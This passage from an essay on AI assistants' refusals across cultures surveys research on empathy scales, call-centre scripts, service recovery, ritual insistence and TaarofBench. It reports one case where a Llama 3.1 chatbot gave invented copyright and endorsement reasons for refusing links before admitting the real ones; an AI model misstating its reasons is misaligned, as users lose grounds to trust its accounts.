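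Better evidence supports the narrower claim that models have a fixed style. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues compared 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 written by people. They coded ten tactics, such as validating feelings and paraphrasing, and found that the models' replies were highly formulaic. People generally like the formula, as the title indicates. The study doesn't establish whether the formula is particularly English.

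Models seem to perform differently in Chinese and English. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) reports large differences between the two in empathetic understanding (r = 0.91) and in recognising hidden emotions (r = 0.80), while social appropriateness stayed stable. The study attributes this to high-context and low-context communication, but a model could also do worse in one language because it was trained less on it. Localised models did well without knowing more facts about emotions, which suggests that "most language models" may be too broad.

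PsyPost's *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use* also gives some reason to doubt that Chinese empathy is concise. In the study it covers, the AI wrote longer and more detailed replies in Chinese than in English, and the researchers had to translate the English ones to keep the lengths similar. The model evidently hadn't learned to be brief from Chinese text, though this doesn't show whether Chinese users would have preferred shorter replies.

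Two small studies looked at users' reactions. *MATE* (2025) had 29 Koreans, aged 19 to 28, talk with GPT-4o and identified two main failures, a formulaic tone and generic validation. Its baseline study had no participants from another country, and Reddit users made much the same complaints in English. Xie, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Prompting Improves the Empathy and Cultural Responsiveness of GPT-Generated Therapy Responses*, had 36 participants judge replies meant for Chinese American family caregivers. Participants found the replies more empathetic when the model was instructed to take the caregivers' culture into account. This suggests that the default manner wasn't ideal for this group, but it doesn't show that low-context communication was the problem.

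### Can one score measure empathy in two languages?

Suppose a developer shows the same refusal to users in Shanghai and Chicago and asks them to rate its empathy from 0 to 100. If Shanghai averages 60 and Chicago 45, users in Shanghai may have found the refusal more empathetic, the Chinese word for "empathy" may mean something slightly different, or people in one city may avoid the bottom of the scale. The developer can compare the averages only if both groups understand the question and use the scale in the same way, which researchers call measurement equivalence, or invariance.

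Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, show how to test for it. The scale (PETS) has ten statements, which people rate on a slider from 0 to 100 after seeing or using a system. Six concern emotional responsiveness, such as "The system considered my mental state," and four concern understanding and trust, such as "I trusted the system."

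Human translators and AI tools translated the statements into Chinese. A panel of bilingual experts merged the versions, and new translators put the result back into English to check for shifts in meaning. "The system sympathized with me" was difficult to translate. The obvious word, 同情 (*tongqing*), often implies pity, so the panel chose 共情 (*gongqing*), which is closer to shared understanding. A developer who translates an empathy script carelessly could use 同情 and have the assistant tell users that it pities them.

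The statistical test starts from a simple model of how a person answers each statement:

$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

Here *x* is a person's rating and *η* is the quality that the statement should measure, such as how emotionally responsive the system seemed. *λ*, the loading, is how strongly the rating depends on that quality. *τ*, the intercept, is the statement's starting level, and *ε* is everything else that affects the answer. If "I trusted the system" had a higher *τ* in Chinese than in English, Chinese speakers would give that statement higher ratings even when both groups thought equally well of the system.

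Researchers fit this model to answers in both languages at once and make it stricter in stages. If the fit barely worsens, they treat the two versions as equivalent. Schmidmaier and colleagues used answers from 200 Chinese speakers and 200 people who had taken the English version. In the table, a CFI of 1 and an RMSEA of 0 would indicate a perfect fit.

| Stage | What must be the same in both languages | CFI | RMSEA |
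|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements belong together | .974 | .082 |
| Metric | Also the loadings (*λ*) | .971 | .081 |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts (*τ*) | .964 | .086 |

By a common rule of thumb, CFI can drop by up to .01 per stage, and both drops are smaller. Schmidmaier and colleagues conclude that scores in the two languages are comparable. The RMSEA is slightly above their preferred limit of .08 throughout, which they attribute to the model's simplicity. Chi-squared, a stricter check, rises by 17.0 and then 32.8 as each stage adds eight constraints. Both increases are larger than chance would usually produce, so the two versions are not identical, though they are similar enough for many purposes.

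The two parts of the scale, emotional responsiveness and understanding-and-trust, also overlapped more in Chinese, with a correlation of .94 compared with .85 in English. When a system seemed warm to Chinese speakers, it almost always also seemed to understand them and deserve trust, so their ratings of its sympathy are harder to separate from a general good impression.

### Low scores are the problem

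Schmidmaier and colleagues showed each person one of four short videos. Two featured companions that expressed understanding and emotion, and two featured plain, task-focused apps. Fifty people per language saw each video. The two language groups rated the companions about the same, but the Chinese speakers rated the plain apps much higher than the other group did, with medians up to 52 points higher for emotional responsiveness.

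Culture is one possible explanation. People from different cultures may recognize empathy in the same way but interpret its absence differently. A Chinese user might find a plain reply normal, while a European user might find it cold. If so, a refusal without sympathy would lose less goodwill in China, which fits Burleson and Mortenson's results.

Schmidmaier and colleagues also offer two more mundane explanations, one of which is a difference in rating habits. Earlier research found that Chinese respondents give fewer extremely low ratings than British ones but don't differ at the top of the scale, which would produce this pattern. The invariance test may not detect such a habit. If people avoid the bottom of all ten sliders equally, their ratings shift together, and the shift appears in the model as a real difference in how empathetic the system seemed.

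The two samples also came from different recruitment companies. The Chinese speakers all lived in mainland China, but the people who took the English version lived in 20 countries, with 167 people in the European Economic Area and only 29 in North America. Their answers are therefore not a reliable guide to the views of Americans, or even of native English speakers.

A developer might try to avoid these problems by comparing refusals within each country, showing some users a version with sympathy and others a version without it. This cancels out any habit that raises all scores equally, but not a reluctance to give very low scores. In the PETS data, the gap in scores between the companions and the plain apps was much smaller among Chinese speakers. If refusals showed the same pattern, a developer might conclude that Chinese users care less about sympathy, when they may only have rated the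 version without it more politely.

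## What happened when call centres exported one scripted style?

Call centres are the closest human precedent for an AI assistant that refuses everyone in the same trained way. Companies in Britain, Denmark, Hong Kong and the Philippines taught their agents nearly the same phrases for showing understanding, whatever language they spoke with callers. Agents didn't always use these phrases, and agents in Denmark followed the rules less than agents in Britain. It is harder to establish what callers thought, and most of the evidence comes from separate research on how customers react when a company apologises or explains itself.

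### How companies designed a voice

In *Styling the worker*, the linguist Cameron (2000) studied seven British call centres, handling matters such as rail tickets, car insurance claims and telephone numbers. She obtained detailed written rules from four of them. Many managers treated their manuals as commercial secrets, so she also met employees away from work, without their employers' knowledge, and read the copies they brought.

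Companies scripted what operators said, sometimes word for word. They also controlled how operators said it, including tone, pace and when to murmur "I see", which Cameron calls "styling". Managers or outside consultants designed the style, and front-line workers had to perform it. One centre's 12-point checklist included whether operators answered the phone with a smile and whether their pitch conveyed sincerity.

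In its guidelines, the car insurance centre told operators to recognise each caller's situation and build a "genuine conversation", but also gave them phrases such as "that must have been very distressing for you". That phrase would suit almost anyone reporting a car accident, so it is still an empathy script.

Supervisors could listen to any call without the operator knowing. Some centres taped every call, and a supervisor later played back examples and criticised them with the worker. Operators giving out telephone numbers had 32 seconds for a standard enquiry.

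Some workers told Cameron that they put the supervisor's requirements ahead of the caller's because the supervisor's opinion had more immediate consequences for them. AI assistants are in a similar position, because the raters whose preferences shape their replies aren't the people they later refuse.

Cameron mainly argues that the style, with its smiling, expressive voice and attention to feelings, matched popular ideas of how women talk. Companies expected it of men too, and called it good customer service. She studied what companies wanted, and left open how far workers complied and what callers thought of them.

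### The same sympathy in four countries

*‘Building Rapport’ with Customers across the World* (Hultgren, 2011) compared the instructions that call centres in four countries gave their agents. In all four countries, the call centres wanted agents to show empathy and suggested similar ways of doing it. The Danish phrase below is a translation.

| Country | Business | Language of calls | Suggested wording |
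|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Insurance | English | "I understand that must be really frustrating for you" |
| Denmark | Mobile phones | Danish | "I understand your problem" |
| Hong Kong | Investment | Mostly Cantonese | "We understand that this is difficult, but we are here to help you" |
| Philippines | Not specified | English, for American callers | "I understand your frustration", followed by a restatement of the problem |

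Agents in all four places also had to let callers hear that they were listening, avoid jargon and tell callers what they were doing. Hultgren classes most of this as positive politeness. But the Danish phrase acknowledges a problem, while the British and Philippine ones name a feeling, so a Danish agent could follow the rule without claiming to know how the caller felt.

The style spread through companies and consultants. The Hong Kong centre was a branch of an American firm, and a manager there openly preferred "doing it the US way". The Danish centre used a consultancy based in Australia and kept English names for the stages of a call. In the Philippines, the workers, not the callers, had to adapt to a foreign style. Agents at some centres in Manila wore baseball caps, reportedly to get into an American mood.

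Hultgren at first called the style North American, but in the 2011 article she argues that it is marked more by commerce than by culture, despite its American origin. If people in Copenhagen or Hong Kong already associate "I understand your frustration" with companies, an AI assistant's refusal may sound to them like customer service, and not particularly American.

### What the agents did

Hultgren then used recorded calls to check how often British and Danish agents obeyed nine of the rules. The figures are percentages of the calls in which a rule could apply.

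| Rule | Britain | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Use the set greeting word for word | 52 | 0 |
| Acknowledge the caller's problem | 55 | 28 |
| Announce a hold in the prescribed way | 79 | 12 |
| Check understanding | 33 | 18 |
| Ask the prescribed questions | 5 | 45 |
| Signal active listening | 100 | 96 |
| Summarise the call | 97 | 100 |
| End on a personal note | 4 | 10 |
| Thank callers or invite them to call again | 11 | 12 |

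The differences in the first five rows were statistically significant, and in four of them British agents followed the rules more than Danish agents. The exception was the rule on questions, which was much stricter in Britain. British agents had to use open questions early in the call and closed ones later, while Danish agents only had to ask two questions of any kind. According to the summary in Linguistics Research Digest's *Is there a global ‘call centre’ speech style?* (2011), the published article covers eight rules and omits this one.

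Of the nine rules, acknowledgement came closest to empathy, which had no rule of its own. The Danish material gave the same example of acknowledgement, "I understand your problem". When a caller had to ring a second time, a British agent said, "I do apologize you had to phone TWICE for the same matter", and promised to find out what was happening. Danish agents tended to skip the acknowledgement and ask for the caller's mobile number, which they needed to find the account.

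### Do Danes just want to get to the point?

Hultgren attributes the gap to a Danish preference for businesslike conversation, in which people show consideration by not wasting each other's time. She cites a comparison of tourist offices in which Danish exchanges were more direct than German ones. Some of the Danish agents also told her they shortened the greeting when callers were waiting.

Her figures only partly fit this explanation. If Danes disliked friendly extras, they should have been especially unwilling to end calls with something like "have a nice weekend". Danes ended nine calls this way and the British three. These numbers are too small to establish a difference, but they show no sign of Danish reluctance. The gap in checking understanding is also weak evidence, because one difference of that size could easily arise by chance among nine comparisons.

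Much of the gap between British and Danish agents in following the hold rules comes from how the rules were worded. British agents had to ask permission to put a caller on hold. Danish agents had to announce the hold and mention that the caller would hear music, and they did both in only three of 25 calls. They mostly said something like "hang on a moment" without mentioning the music, which counted as breaking the rule.

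Danish grammar may account for some of the trouble with the greeting, which included the words "you are speaking with". Danish has two words for "you", the familiar *du* and the formal *De*, which is so rare that one agent joked he would use it only if a prince rang. The centre's script used *du*. Sixteen of the 18 agents whose greetings Hultgren lists avoided it, often by saying "it is" followed by their name, and one mumbled the pronoun so nobody could tell which it was. The wording is neutral in English, but in Danish the agents had to choose between sounding too familiar and sounding absurdly formal. Developers who translate a refusal from English can create the same problem.

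Enforcement may also have been weaker in Denmark. The British company called agents in on a Saturday for an "empathy course", while the Danish one ran none. Managers in Denmark wouldn't let Hultgren see their assessments, and she got conflicting accounts of whether breaking the rules affected pay. New Danish recruits were sarcastic about the training in general, giving answers such as "cake" when a trainer asked what they expected from the course. Hultgren acknowledges that they may have been resisting scripts themselves, not just American manners.

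The two companies were also in different businesses. Someone calling about a pension or an insurance policy may need more patience than someone calling about a mobile phone, whatever their nationality. With only one company from each country, the study can't separate the effects of national culture from those of sector, management or the wording of a rule.

The interviews support a somewhat different explanation, which is that Danish agents disliked familiarity with strangers. Most of them objected to using callers' first names. "You need to have distance, because you don't know the person," one said. When an American consultant told agents to thank people for calling, they protested that it didn't come naturally, and the phrase never appears in the recorded Danish calls. Brown and Levinson would call keeping this distance negative politeness, so the agents who ignored the script may have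 been trying to be polite. Many also thought a good agent was one who could say no.

### "Can I have your telephone number, Chris?"

British agents reduced the script in their own way, using the caller's name in 87% of calls, compared with 29% in Denmark, where no rule required it. According to Linguistics Research Digest's *Good morning customer, how may I help you?* (2017), Hultgren later checked 79 calls at a Scottish centre against 21 rules and found that agents put the rules that made calls efficient ahead of those that made callers feel cared for. Of the caring rules, they most often followed the one about using the customer's name.

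*Why do call centre staff use your name all the time, Chris?* (2017) describes a call in which an agent said "Chris" five times within a few minutes. Saying a name takes a fraction of a second and doesn't invite an answer, whereas small talk can start a conversation that the agent then has to end. Agents also had to finish by asking whether there was anything else they could help with, although the best answer for them was "no", according to The Open University's *The language of call centres and why it can “offend the ears”*.

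Hultgren calls this "rationalised politeness". In *Vocatives as rationalized politeness* (2017), she argues that new conventions like this one come more from people's work setting than from one culture imposing itself on another. Agents had to sound personal and be quick, so they overused the device that took the least time.

An AI assistant has no queue of callers, but a similar process could shape its refusals. GPT-4o's near-constant apologies may reflect what its raters rewarded rather than how much users liked them.

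### Sympathy from a debt collector

Most of these callers wanted help, and the agent usually wanted to give it. Debt collection calls have more in common with refusals, because the collector has to press a demand the other person would rather not hear. A linguist who had worked as a collector for a British utility company later analysed its 31-page training manual, call guide and scoring criteria, and interviewed eight collectors. The collectors handled energy debts owed by small and medium-sized businesses.

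Collectors had to ask for the full balance in fixed words, and they failed the call if they changed any. They had to reject the customer's first offer unless it covered the whole debt. To control the conversation, they could interrupt the customer or add pressure by putting them on hold. But they lost marks for talking over people, and they had to build rapport and show empathy, which the scoring criteria distinguished from sympathy. If a customer objected to paying, an approved response was "I'm sorry to hear that."

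Suppose a café owner explains that trade has been poor and offers half of what she owes. A collector following the manual would say he was sorry to hear that, then refuse the offer anyway. The manual also advised letting angry customers vent, partly because the collector could then regain control of the conversation more easily.

Collectors complained of "mixed messages", and one summed up the approach as "helping you to pay us". The linguist argues that this mixture could provoke anger, because people who see themselves as customers expect consideration, those who see themselves as debtors expect a demand, and the calls signalled both. This is a prediction because the company didn't release recordings of real calls, though the linguist's own experience of the job supports it.

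An AI assistant that refuses a request has a similar double role as helper and gatekeeper. A user who asks for a false medical certificate hears sympathy and a refusal in the same voice. The linguist proposed letting collectors choose their own words, since they could judge whether the person on the line needed firmness or kindness.

### How customers take apologies and explanations

Stories suggest that exported friendliness can go badly wrong. When McDonald's opened its first restaurant in Moscow and trained the staff in American-style friendliness, some customers reportedly thought the staff were mocking them. Hultgren treats such reports as anecdotes. Research on service recovery, or what a business does after a problem occurs, provides more systematic evidence.

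Mattila and Patterson compared American and East Asian customers in two papers. In *Service Recovery and Fairness Perceptions in Collectivist and Individualist Contexts* (2004), explaining what had gone wrong improved both groups' perceptions. Compensation made the outcome seem fairer, particularly to Americans. In *The impact of culture on consumers' perceptions of service recovery efforts* (2004), set in restaurants, an explanation made Americans less likely to overlook the circumstances when deciding who was to blame, but hardly changed whom East Asians blamed. Mattila and Patterson interpret this as a difference in how sensitive the two groups are to circumstances. An explanation may therefore be welcome to both groups but affect them differently, correcting Americans' judgement about blame and mainly showing consideration to East Asians.

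A study in Malaysia found that explaining a delay to customers could do harm. In *Cultural Differences in the Effect of an Explanation on Consumers' Perceived Justice*, Boo and Ting (2011) asked 187 Malay, Chinese and Indian bank workers to imagine a long wait in a restaurant. Half read that two staff had called in sick, and the other half got no explanation. The ratings below show how fair the workers considered the restaurant's handling of the problem, on a scale from 1 to 7.

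| Group | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Malay | 4.45 | 3.96 |
| Chinese | 3.80 | 3.45 |
| Indian | 3.93 | 3.78 |

Across the three groups combined, the drop was larger than chance would usually produce. Boo and Ting suggest that customers took the explanation as an attempt to avoid blame. They think this reaction was strongest among Chinese customers, for whom an apology means accepting responsibility, so an excuse seems to take the apology back. If they are right, "I'm sorry, but" could be a poor way to begin a refusal in Chinese.

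The evidence for that last step is thin. Perceived fairness fell most among the Malays, though the groups didn't differ reliably in how much it fell. Chinese participants were less satisfied than Malays when they got an explanation (3.4 compared with 4.0), but the study never varied the apology by itself. Being short of staff is also a weak excuse that a customer may have heard before, and an explanation with new information might have worked better. Wang and Mattila (2011), who studied failures in air travel, found that cultures differ in which types of explanation seem fair.

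Researchers disagree more about courtesy. Chebat, Roth and Chebat, in *How culture moderates the effects of justice in service recovery*, analysed 150 questionnaires from young, educated consumers in Japan and Canada. Money and a quick solution reduced anger, especially among more individualistic consumers, but politeness and signs of respect had no measurable effect on either group. *The Role of Cultural Tightness-Looseness in the Ethics of Service Recovery* reports that people with a "tight" orientation, who attach great importance to social norms, wanted an apology rather than compensation after a failure. People with a "loose" orientation were satisfied with either. This orientation varies between individuals, so two customers in the same city may want different things.

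Yani-De-Soriano, Hanel and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the role of customers*, surveyed 414 real customers in three countries. Customers everywhere valued fair treatment, but in cultures the researchers class as "feminine", which put more weight on care than on competition, employees had to show more effort before customers were satisfied. With only three countries, many other national differences could explain this pattern. The finding still raises a difficulty for AI, because an assistant's apology appears instantly, without the visible effort of a person phoning a colleague or searching a file.

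National culture may also matter less than these comparisons suggest. A survey of 151 people in Singapore who had complained about a service found that they wanted the same qualities in staff as British customers, although earlier work had found different preferences in Saudi Arabia. The researchers thought the similarity arose because Singapore and Britain both have highly developed service economies. People who have dealt with many call centres may come to expect similar treatment wherever they live, which would fit Hultgren's view that the style is mainly commercial.

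In all these studies the company had failed the customer, as in the experiments on chatbots that apologised for errors. Both are therefore a better guide to mistaken refusals than to justified ones.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI developers, like call-centre companies, separate designing a style from delivering it. They also score samples of speech against a standard and use much the same phrases in many languages. But call-centre agents didn't fully follow the prescribed style. Even British agents used the prescribed greeting in only half of their calls, and Danish agents never used it. Because agents kept changing the script, the call-centre experience isn't evidence that one script works everywhere.

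A model has no reluctance of this kind. Once training has made a phrase likely, the model will produce it as readily for a Danish user as for an American one, so both get the style undiluted. Models do violate their developers' rules, as ChatGPT did when it told people they weren't broken, but such lapses don't come from a sense of local manners.

Managers also learned from agents' reluctance. When Danish agents refused to thank people for calling, the company learned early, before many customers had heard the phrase, that it sounded wrong in Danish. Developers get no such warning from a model, so they have to ask users in each country or wait for them to complain.

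AI replies also go out without a local person to correct them. The agent who mumbled her pronoun had noticed a problem that the script's writers had missed, and she solved it mid-call. A model can adapt its wording to what a user writes, and businesses can give it instructions for their own customers, but someone must have anticipated the need in training or in those instructions. Central control does make correction faster. When OpenAI decided that ChatGPT's reassurances were overbearing, it could replace the model for users everywhere, while a call-centre company would have had to retrain its agents and then persuade them to comply.

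## What happens to empathy when the answer stays no?

A user who still wants the fake medical certificate may keep asking for it. If every reply opens with the same regret and understanding, the words soon sound scripted. Research on airline staff suggests that a lot of sympathy also makes practical help less satisfying, particularly late in a conversation. But people interpret repeated requests differently. Among friends in Quito, insistence can show affection, while an Australian student took a Chinese tutor's repeated invitation as harassment.

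### Sympathy at the airline desk

Marinova, Singh and Singh (2018), in *Frontline Problem-Solving Effectiveness*, analysed 102 filmed encounters between airline staff and passengers with problems such as lost bags and missed flights. The footage came from *Airline*, a television series shot with easyJet in Liverpool and Luton and with Southwest in Chicago and Los Angeles. The researchers cut the encounters into 373 segments of 20 to 60 seconds and measured what the staff said in each.

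The researchers separated two kinds of talk. Solving work shows competence and action on the customer's problem, with words such as "investigate" and "offer". Relational work builds a bond with the customer, with words such as "sorry", "appreciate" and "hello". The researchers counted words from a list for each, giving stronger words more weight. Coders who watched without sound judged the passengers' satisfaction from their faces, posture and gestures.

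The statistical model estimates how much extra solving work raises satisfaction. It lets the answer depend on how far the encounter has gone and how much relational work comes with it. For staff who smile about as much as average, the published coefficients give:

$$E = -0.03 + 0.13\,t - (0.01 + 0.09\,t)\,R$$

*E* is the effect of solving work on satisfaction, and *t* is the segment number, from 1 to 5. *R* is the amount of relational work, in standard deviations above or below average. When *R* is above average, the last term reduces the benefit of solving work, and does so by more as the encounter goes on. The formula matches the paper's figures, below, to within 0.05. Brackets mark effects too small to tell apart from zero.

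| Relational work | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.28 | 0.91 | 1.54 |
| Average | (0.10) | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| High | (−0.07) | (−0.16) | (−0.25) |

"Low" and "high" mean two standard deviations below and above the average, so the rows describe unusually brisk and sympathetic staff. Solving work helped more and more when staff were brisk, but it never had a reliable effect when they were very sympathetic.

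Apologies and other relational work had no reliable effect of their own on passengers' satisfaction in the films, but they weakened the benefit of problem-solving. The same effort to find a new flight satisfied a passenger less when a lot of sympathy came with it. Marinova and colleagues think passengers in a hurry see sympathy as a distraction from the work. They expect people to tolerate it best at the start, while the employee is still finding out what has gone wrong.

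The figures are less firm than they look in the table. The average encounter had fewer than four segments, so the 1.54 depends on the longest ones. Staff who did a lot of one kind of talk also tended to do a lot of the other, which makes the effects of the two harder to separate. The researchers repeated the analysis on the 90 encounters with the most direct conversation and write that the conclusions didn't change, but the result for relational work fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. They don't compare British and American passengers.

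### An experiment with the same ending

A second study by Marinova and colleagues gives cleaner evidence. They recruited 568 people in the United States who had flown in the previous two years. Each listened to a computer-voiced conversation about a lost bag or a missed flight, in which the agent did a little or a lot of each kind of work. In every version, the passenger got the same solution and the agent used the same number of words, so the sympathetic agents didn't take longer.

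| Change in the agent's talk | Lost bag | Missed flight |
|---|---|---|
| More solving work, with little sympathy | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| More solving work, with a lot of sympathy | (0.21) | 0.44 |
| More sympathy, with little solving work | (0.18) | (0.07) |
| More sympathy, with a lot of solving work | −0.39 | −0.43 |

Here extra sympathy did lower satisfaction, but only when the agent was already working hard on the problem. When the agent was doing little, sympathy made no reliable difference. This result suggests that an assistant would gain nothing by answering a second request with only more sympathy, and that adding sympathy to a good alternative could make the alternative less welcome.

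A popular account of the research in The Conversation goes further and advises staff to apologise or empathise only in the first five to seven seconds. The paper doesn't support such an exact limit. It measured words over segments of at least 20 seconds, and solving work still raised satisfaction at the end of encounters with an average amount of relational work. It's also unclear how the advice would apply to a chatbot, whose user reads a whole reply at once. The nearest equivalent would be to put any apology in the first reply and leave it out of later ones.

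The most relevant cases for refusals would be those the airline couldn't fix. Marinova and colleagues write that solving work matters "even if service recovery is not feasible", but they don't analyse such cases separately. Their evidence is the experiment, where the outcome was the same for everyone and the passenger always got some solution. The Conversation describes a similar test involving a lost bag that held clothes for a job interview. People were more satisfied when the agent offered three comparable solutions instead of one, even though the customer chose the same solution either way.

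So people value the search for options as well as the result, but nobody has shown that the search consoles a person who gets nothing. The user who wants the certificate falls between these cases, because they can't have the document but may still be able to get a day off.

### When asking again is friendly

In some places, people expect a host to keep asking after a guest has said no. In role-plays run by Félix-Brasdefer (2003), Americans who spoke Spanish as a second language turned down invitations from Latin Americans, who insisted strongly. *Insistence among family and friends in Quiteño Spanish* (Placencia, 2008) reports that 80% of the participants said afterwards that they had felt uncomfortable, forced or even "corralled". A later study by Félix-Brasdefer, reported by Elias in *Pragmalinguistic and Sociopragmatic Variation*, found that Mexican men did not regard insistence as a threat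 to face.

Placencia studied insistence among middle-class families and friends in Quito, Ecuador. In one exchange from her recordings and notes, a 42-year-old woman says she would like to borrow a jogging suit, and her 70-year-old aunt suggests they buy one. The niece says she doesn't need one. The aunt brings it up three more times over two days, pointing out that the suits are cheap, and the niece refuses each time.

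In Brown and Levinson's theory, each new suggestion would be a further threat to the niece's freedom. Placencia reads it as a way for the aunt to show that she cares. *Confianza*, a closeness and trust that gives people the right to press one another, makes this acceptable. Without it, the same behaviour could be offensive. Placencia also found signs that younger people in Quito are less keen on insistence, so a user's age may matter even within one city.

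Spanish speakers also differ among themselves. Placencia cites a comparison of what hosts say when a guest gets up to leave. In Santiago, Chile, the host is expected to protest ("Why so early?"). In Valencia, Spain, a common answer is *porque quieres*, "because you want to", which leaves the decision to the guest.

The way people refuse can also change after the first round. Elias summarises García's research on Peruvians, who first turned down an invitation respectfully, then became warmer and more companionable when the other person insisted. This is the opposite of the approach the airline results would support. But the situations are very different, because a stranded passenger mostly wants a flight, while a Peruvian guest has no problem to solve and is protecting a friendship.

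*Not Just a "Bu"* (Zhang, 2012) draws on Chen, Ye and Zhang (1995) to distinguish substantive from ritual refusals in Chinese. A substantive refusal means no, while a ritual refusal is a polite gesture, and both sides expect the offer to be repeated. The paper also reports a list of 22 Chinese refusal strategies, including "external no, internal yes" and its opposite, "external yes, internal no", so a listener can't always tell from the words alone which answer the speaker intends.

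Sadler and Eröz's *I Refuse You!* gives an example of a refusal ritual that only one side knows. An American host offers more cake to a guest from a culture where people politely refuse twice and accept the third offer. The guest refuses twice, the second time saying he couldn't eat another bite. The host believes him and doesn't offer again, so he goes home hungry.

### Taarof and language models

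Iranians call their system of ritual politeness *taarof*. A taxi driver at the end of a ride may say "Be my guest this time", and the passenger should insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) introduces TaarofBench, which tests whether language models use taarof at the right times. Each of its 450 scenarios describes a place, two people and a remark, and the model has to reply as one of the two people. Taarof is expected in about 70% of the scenarios and out of place in the rest.

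The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to three groups of 11 people. The figures are the percentages of replies that fitted Iranian expectations.

| Who replied | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 82 | 91 |
| Heritage speakers of Persian | 60 | 87 |
| Non-Iranians | 42 | 82 |
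| The five models | 34–42 | 76–93 |

The models did about as well as people who didn't know the custom. Their replies weren't rude, which is the more useful finding for anyone who designs refusals. A standard politeness classifier rated 84% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 42% met Iranian expectations when taarof was called for. A developer who uses a single measure of politeness to check replies in many countries could miss this kind of failure.

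Part of the problem was that the models did not apply what they had already learned. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues put the scenarios in Persian instead of English, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 each improved by more than 30 percentage points. Further training on pairs of suitable and unsuitable replies raised a small Llama model's score on the taarof scenarios from 37% to 79%, close to that of native speakers. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better without special training.

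Insistence that is customary in one culture can be unwelcome in another. In one scenario, a host who has offered chocolate several times to a guest who is full says, "I won't take no for an answer. Just try one piece." By Iranian custom, the guest should accept the chocolate out of respect, even without meaning to eat it. One non-Iranian participant answered, "Excuse me? I said no!"

TaarofBench stops after one reply, so it can't show whether a model could keep up a ritual over several rounds. It also has models act as guests, friends and employees, not as assistants refusing a request. Its clearest lesson for refusals is that an assistant may mistake a polite "no" to the alternative it offers for a real one. If an Iranian user answers the offer of an honest message with "No, I don't want to trouble you", the assistant may take this literally and withdraw the most useful part of its reply.

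### What a soft refusal leaves open

Suppose the assistant first answers, "I'm afraid I can't really manage a certificate at the moment." A user who usually takes a first "no" as final will hear a polite decision and may think it rude to ask again. Someone used to ritual refusals, or to friends who expect some persuasion, may hear an obstacle that a little more explanation could remove. To this user, asking again is considerate, since giving up at once could look like a lack of interest.

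The wording encourages this second reading. "At the moment" implies that the answer could change, and "can't really" suggests a difficulty without naming it. According to Zhang, Chinese speakers think it important to protect the other person's face and to leave themselves a way out. A vague refusal does both well between people who will meet again. An assistant with a fixed rule doesn't need a way out, and a user who thinks the answer could change will feel misled when it stays the same.

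A soft answer can also be a sign of distance rather than closeness. According to an overview of research from Indiana University, speakers of Zapotec, an indigenous language of Mexico, may directly refuse a request from someone in their own group. They normally promise an outsider help whether or not they can give it, because a refusal would seem too impolite. The outsider would have to ask again to find out whether the promise was real.

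Most of this research is far removed from AI refusals because it concerns offers, invitations and suggestions, where the person who insists is being generous. Someone who asks three times for a forged certificate wants something for themselves, and people may judge that less kindly even in Quito or Tehran. No study described here has tested whether users in these places are more likely to ask a machine again after a soft refusal. The safer conclusion is that an assistant can be gentle with the person but should leave no doubt about the decision.

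### The same apology with a new excuse

Repeated apologies do little to restore trust in robots. Esterwood and Robert (2023) tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot that kept making mistakes. According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), none of the four fully restored people's belief in the robot's ability or integrity after three failures. Denials consistently worked worst, and the other three about equally well. The review *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) adds that trust falls especially sharply when a robot breaks a promise.

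An assistant that refuses the same request three times is at least consistent, unlike a robot that proves unreliable by making three mistakes. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a closer comparison because its robot declined to help. In a firefighting game, 38 people worked with a robot that refused one call for assistance. Half of them read "I'm busy," and the other half read that the robot had to help someone leave the building first. Neither message contained an apology.

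| Trust in the robot, from 1 to 10 | "I'm busy" | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Just after it | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| At the end of the game | 6.2 | 7.9 |

Giving a reason barely reduced the initial loss of trust, but trust recovered almost completely among the people who received one. Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react to a rejection emotionally and weigh the explanation later. A developer who asks for a rating immediately after a refusal could therefore conclude that reasons don't matter. However, the robot in the game came back to help after 30 seconds, and saving a stranger from a fire is a very strong reason to refuse. The weaker stock reasons that Nahar and colleagues used had little effect once refusals became frequent.

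The reason for a refusal also has to stay the same. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a November 2024 conversation between a user and Llama 3.1 in DuckDuckGo's chatbot. The user asked for links to the chatbot's sources. The model replied that it couldn't provide them, suggested search terms and apologised for any inconvenience. When the user asked why not, it said that links might violate copyright or look like an endorsement, and repeated the apology. When the user objected that this made no sense, the model said that its training data contained no web addresses and that it had instructions not to give direct links. It withdrew the claims about copyright and endorsement, and apologised for the confusion.

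The third apology was the best of the three because the model admitted a specific fault. But by then the user had heard two different explanations and had good reason to doubt both. Only the regret had stayed the same. If the model had said at the start that it couldn't give links and didn't know why, it would have had less to apologise for.

The same model never apologised when it refused the harmful requests from Li and colleagues. This request was innocent, so the conversation, though only one example, supports the suspicion that models apologise more when they can't do something than when they object to it.

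### When the user is in distress

The advice to drop sympathy after the first reply could harm users who turn to the assistant for emotional support. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) describes people who had come to rely on a chatbot for comfort and then received scripted lines such as "I can't continue this conversation". Some took this as outright rejection and said they had to "fight with AI to get empathy".

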